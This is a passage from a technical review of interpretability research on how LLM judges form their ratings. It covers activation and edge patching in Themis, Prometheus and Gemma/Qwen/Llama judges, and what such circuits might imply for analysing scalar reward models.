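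In Themis, the last MLP had the largest effect of any MLP at the last token. In Prometheus, the last MLP had a strongly negative effect, meaning that copying its output from the better summary made the rating worse. Nadaf, by contrast, found a near-zero effect for late MLPs in Skywork. This difference fits the suspicion that Nadaf's swaps did not reach the last token, since Vasava and Jiang made sure theirs did.

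In Themis, the 17 MLPs from layer 15 upwards had an average recovery of about 0.15. Their recoveries add up to more than 2.5, probably because each MLP builds on the output of those before it.

Vasava and Jiang also ran the experiment on Llama-3-8B before any training as a judge. Attention carried information about the error to the last token in the same layers as in the trained judge, and the late MLPs had similar effects in both models. Most of the pathway therefore existed before judge training. Training mainly reduced the average effect of the MLPs below layer 15 at the last token, from 0.056 to 0.010, and made the rating readable two layers earlier. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained model changed its rating for only about 39% of the pairs.

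The researchers kept only pairs whose rating changed by at least a minimum amount. These were 25% to 40% of the pairs with errors in grammar, spelling or word order, and 50% to 70% of those with errors of meaning. The results therefore describe how a judge processes errors that affect its rating, and give little evidence about why other errors have little or no effect.

### The judge circuits study

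In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) investigated which connections between model components carry a rating. They studied Gemma-3 (12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion) and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model rated, from 1 to 5, the grammar of a sentence (CoLA), the logical consistency of two sentences (MNLI), the similarity of two sentences (STS-B), the helpfulness of a response (RewardBench) and the positivity of a review (Yelp).

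Each pair consists of two texts with opposite labels and the same number of tokens. For RewardBench, these are the preferred and dispreferred responses, so this part of the study is close to the swap that would be needed in a reward model. Feldhus and colleagues call the texts minimal pairs, although neither is an edit of the other. Equal length aligns the instruction and the rating position across the two texts, but not the words of the responses.

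As the output measure, the study uses the expected rating, in which P(k) is the probability of rating k:

E = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5)

A judge that gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 20% has an expected rating of 3.5. The expected rating is more like a reward score than the single most likely rating is, because it responds to small changes in the probabilities.

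An edge is a connection from one component's output to another's input. Testing an edge exactly takes a path patch, and Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges on the grammar task alone. Edge attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate that Haklay and colleagues extended to connections between tokens, covers all of them at once. For an edge from sender S to receiver R at the same token,

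score(S → R) = m · (S_source − S_target) · ∇R

where ∇R is the gradient of the expected rating with respect to the receiver's input in the target run. The score is large if the sender's output differs between the texts in a direction to which the rating is sensitive. For an edge from token i to token j, the sender is the vector V that an attention head takes from token i, the receiver is the head's output Z at token j, and the formula includes the attention weight A between them:

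score(V_i → Z_j) = m · A_ji · (V_i,source − V_i,target) · ∇Z_j

This treats the attention weight as fixed, so it captures changes in what the head moves but not in where it attends.

The sign m is +1 if the source text has the higher expected rating and −1 if it has the lower one. It is needed because the study copies from the better text into the worse one in half of the pairs and does the reverse in the other half. In reward-model terms, the study mixes denoising with noising, so its recovery figures combine recovery with loss. A set of edges that does well in one direction and badly in the other could score in the middle.

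The estimate can miss important components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that where the gradient is close to zero, the score is small however much the component matters. Expected ratings are prone to this near the ends of the scale. If a judge gives a 99% probability to a rating of 1 and 1% to a rating of 2, adding 1 to the logit for "2" raises the expected rating by only 0.017. If the two ratings are equally likely, the same change raises it by 0.23. The errors may be concentrated in a few components, which would make them easier to correct. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the error to four components in GPT-2.

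### How few edges restore the rating

Feldhus and colleagues checked the estimates by starting from the target run, restoring the highest-ranked edges to their source values, and measuring the median recovery. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly the whole difference in expected rating. Restoring random edges recovered almost nothing. On RewardBench, restoring only five edges in Gemma-3-27B gave a median recovery of 1.02.

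This result is limited evidence about where the model forms its rating because, as with any denoising near the output, patching a handful of late edges can restore the rating even if thousands of earlier ones produced it. Feldhus and colleagues describe the five edges as lying deep in the network. Random edges are also a weak comparison unless they come from equally late layers.

The four failures came from two models. In Gemma-3-12B, recovery stayed near zero on RewardBench and Yelp. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose slowly on MNLI, and on Yelp it peaked at about 0.40 before falling. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the Gemma failures to a judging mechanism that is mixed up with the model's other functions. Small gradients may have contributed to the Yelp failure, where the model's expected rating for low-rated reviews averaged 1.01, but they can't fully explain it, since models with averages of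 1.06 to 1.11 did well on the same task.

It is also uncertain which edges matter, especially on preference data. When the researchers split the RewardBench pairs into halves and traced each half separately, the two lists of 100 edges overlapped by 26% to 44%, depending on the model (shared edges divided by all distinct edges). The overlap expected by chance was less than 7%, while the overlap on some other tasks exceeded 70%. The researchers then compared their edges with those found by ACDC, a slower method that tests each edge with its own run. On ten MNLI pairs, the overlap was only 3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 2% for Gemma-3-12B, though it was higher for whole components, at 16% and 31%. Several different sets of edges can apparently reproduce the same ratings, so the study is better evidence about broad regions of the network than about particular connections.

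### A shared evaluator and its output formats

In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences 3 out of 5, then answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. To find the source of such inconsistencies, Feldhus and colleagues traced each task through the model twice, once with a prompt for a rating and once with a prompt for a label such as "Yes" or "No". They call the edges found with both prompts the "latent evaluator" and those found with only one prompt the "task formatters". For the grammar task, tracing identified 17 attention heads in Gemma-3-12B, of which 3 were shared, 9 were specific to ratings and 5 were specific to labels. The shared edges were mostly in the middle and late layers, and the format-specific edges were mostly near the end.

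The shared part might only process text in general. To test this, the researchers set its components to zero and measured the damage to the model's knowledge, then did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen components of the same type. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about clinical knowledge, where guessing scores 25%, and on completing factual statements.

| Model | Components removed | Clinical questions | With random removal | Factual statements | With random removal |
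|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 78% → 48% | 20% | 45% → 5% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLPs | 76% → 47% | 22% | 63% → 6% | 12% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 79% → 18% | 56% | 60% → 50% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLPs | 88% → 85% | 63% | 62% → 54% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLPs | 79% → 82% | 80% | 59% → 46% | 62% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the evaluator is a specialised part of every model except Gemma-3-12B, because removing it generally harms knowledge less than removing random components. That conclusion seems too strong for the two smallest models, which could barely complete a factual statement without the evaluator. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the evaluator hurt factual recall more than removing random components did.

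The control also covers only half of the argument. The evidence that judging collapses without the evaluator comes from a different intervention, which replaced the evaluator's edges one after another with states from the other text. By design, this pushes the rating towards the other text's rating. To show that the evaluator matters specially for judging, the researchers would also have to remove the random components and check whether the ratings stay intact.

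A more direct test copied the evaluator's states from a prompt that had earned a high rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would otherwise get a negative answer. If the shared part carries the judgement, the answer should become positive. On RewardBench, it did for all 84 pairs in Qwen2.5-7B, for 41% in Qwen2.5-14B, and for 5% to 22% in the other three models, based on 26 pairs or fewer each. On MNLI, the rate was 99% in Qwen2.5-7B and at most 4.2% in the other models.

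Feldhus and colleagues attribute the low rates to the formatters, which they think fail to pass the judgement on. They acknowledge that the evaluator's own states may instead depend on the format, but think other experiments support their view. In one, they averaged the difference between high- and low-rated sentences on the grammar task and added it to the evaluator's states on RewardBench. This raised the expected rating to almost 5 in both Qwen models. Rating prompts, at least, therefore probably share a direction for "good". The claim that every format relies on the same judgement is well supported in only one of the five models.

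### What could carry over to reward models

Position bias between answers and the depth of 0.58 both depend on seeing two answers, so neither has a counterpart in a scalar reward model. Findings about the last few layers are also unlikely to transfer, because a judge has to turn its assessment into a digit or a word there, whereas a reward model has a reward head in place of the unembedding. Judges that grade one answer are still affected by the list of options they choose from, which a reward head doesn't have. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges that choose a score from a rubric and found that some favoured the first option in the list and others the last.

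The route that Vasava and Jiang traced is a better candidate. The architecture already requires attention to carry any difference to the last token, and the untrained language model used the same middle layers as the judge. Skywork has 32 layers and starts from a closely related Llama model. A first test that takes little compute would be to swap attention outputs at its last token, especially in layers 13 to 15. The exact layers may differ, since a reward model has no instruction after the response and may have to collect the information sooner.

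Length bias could take a similar form in a reward model, because length is a property of a single response. But a direction found in a pairwise judge may represent which of two answers is longer, and a reward model scores each response without comparing it to another. Researchers would have to find the direction again using single responses.

As a control, Feldhus and colleagues added random vectors to Gemma-3-12B's evaluator, with the same lengths as their steering vectors. The average expected rating fell in all 20 runs that transferred between tasks. In one comparison, the real vectors raised it from 3.44 to 4.61, while the random ones lowered it to between 1.80 and 2.21. Damaging the judge's states thus lowered its ratings, as a worse answer would. If reward models respond in the same way, the 30-point effect of Skywork's first MLP is even more likely to have come from damage.

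Edge attribution patching needs little change for a reward model. The reward model's score replaces the expected rating, and because the score has no upper or lower limit, the gradient does not vanish at the ends of a scale. Researchers could start with the RewardBench pairs from the judge circuits study, but they would have to recheck the token counts with each reward model's tokenizer.
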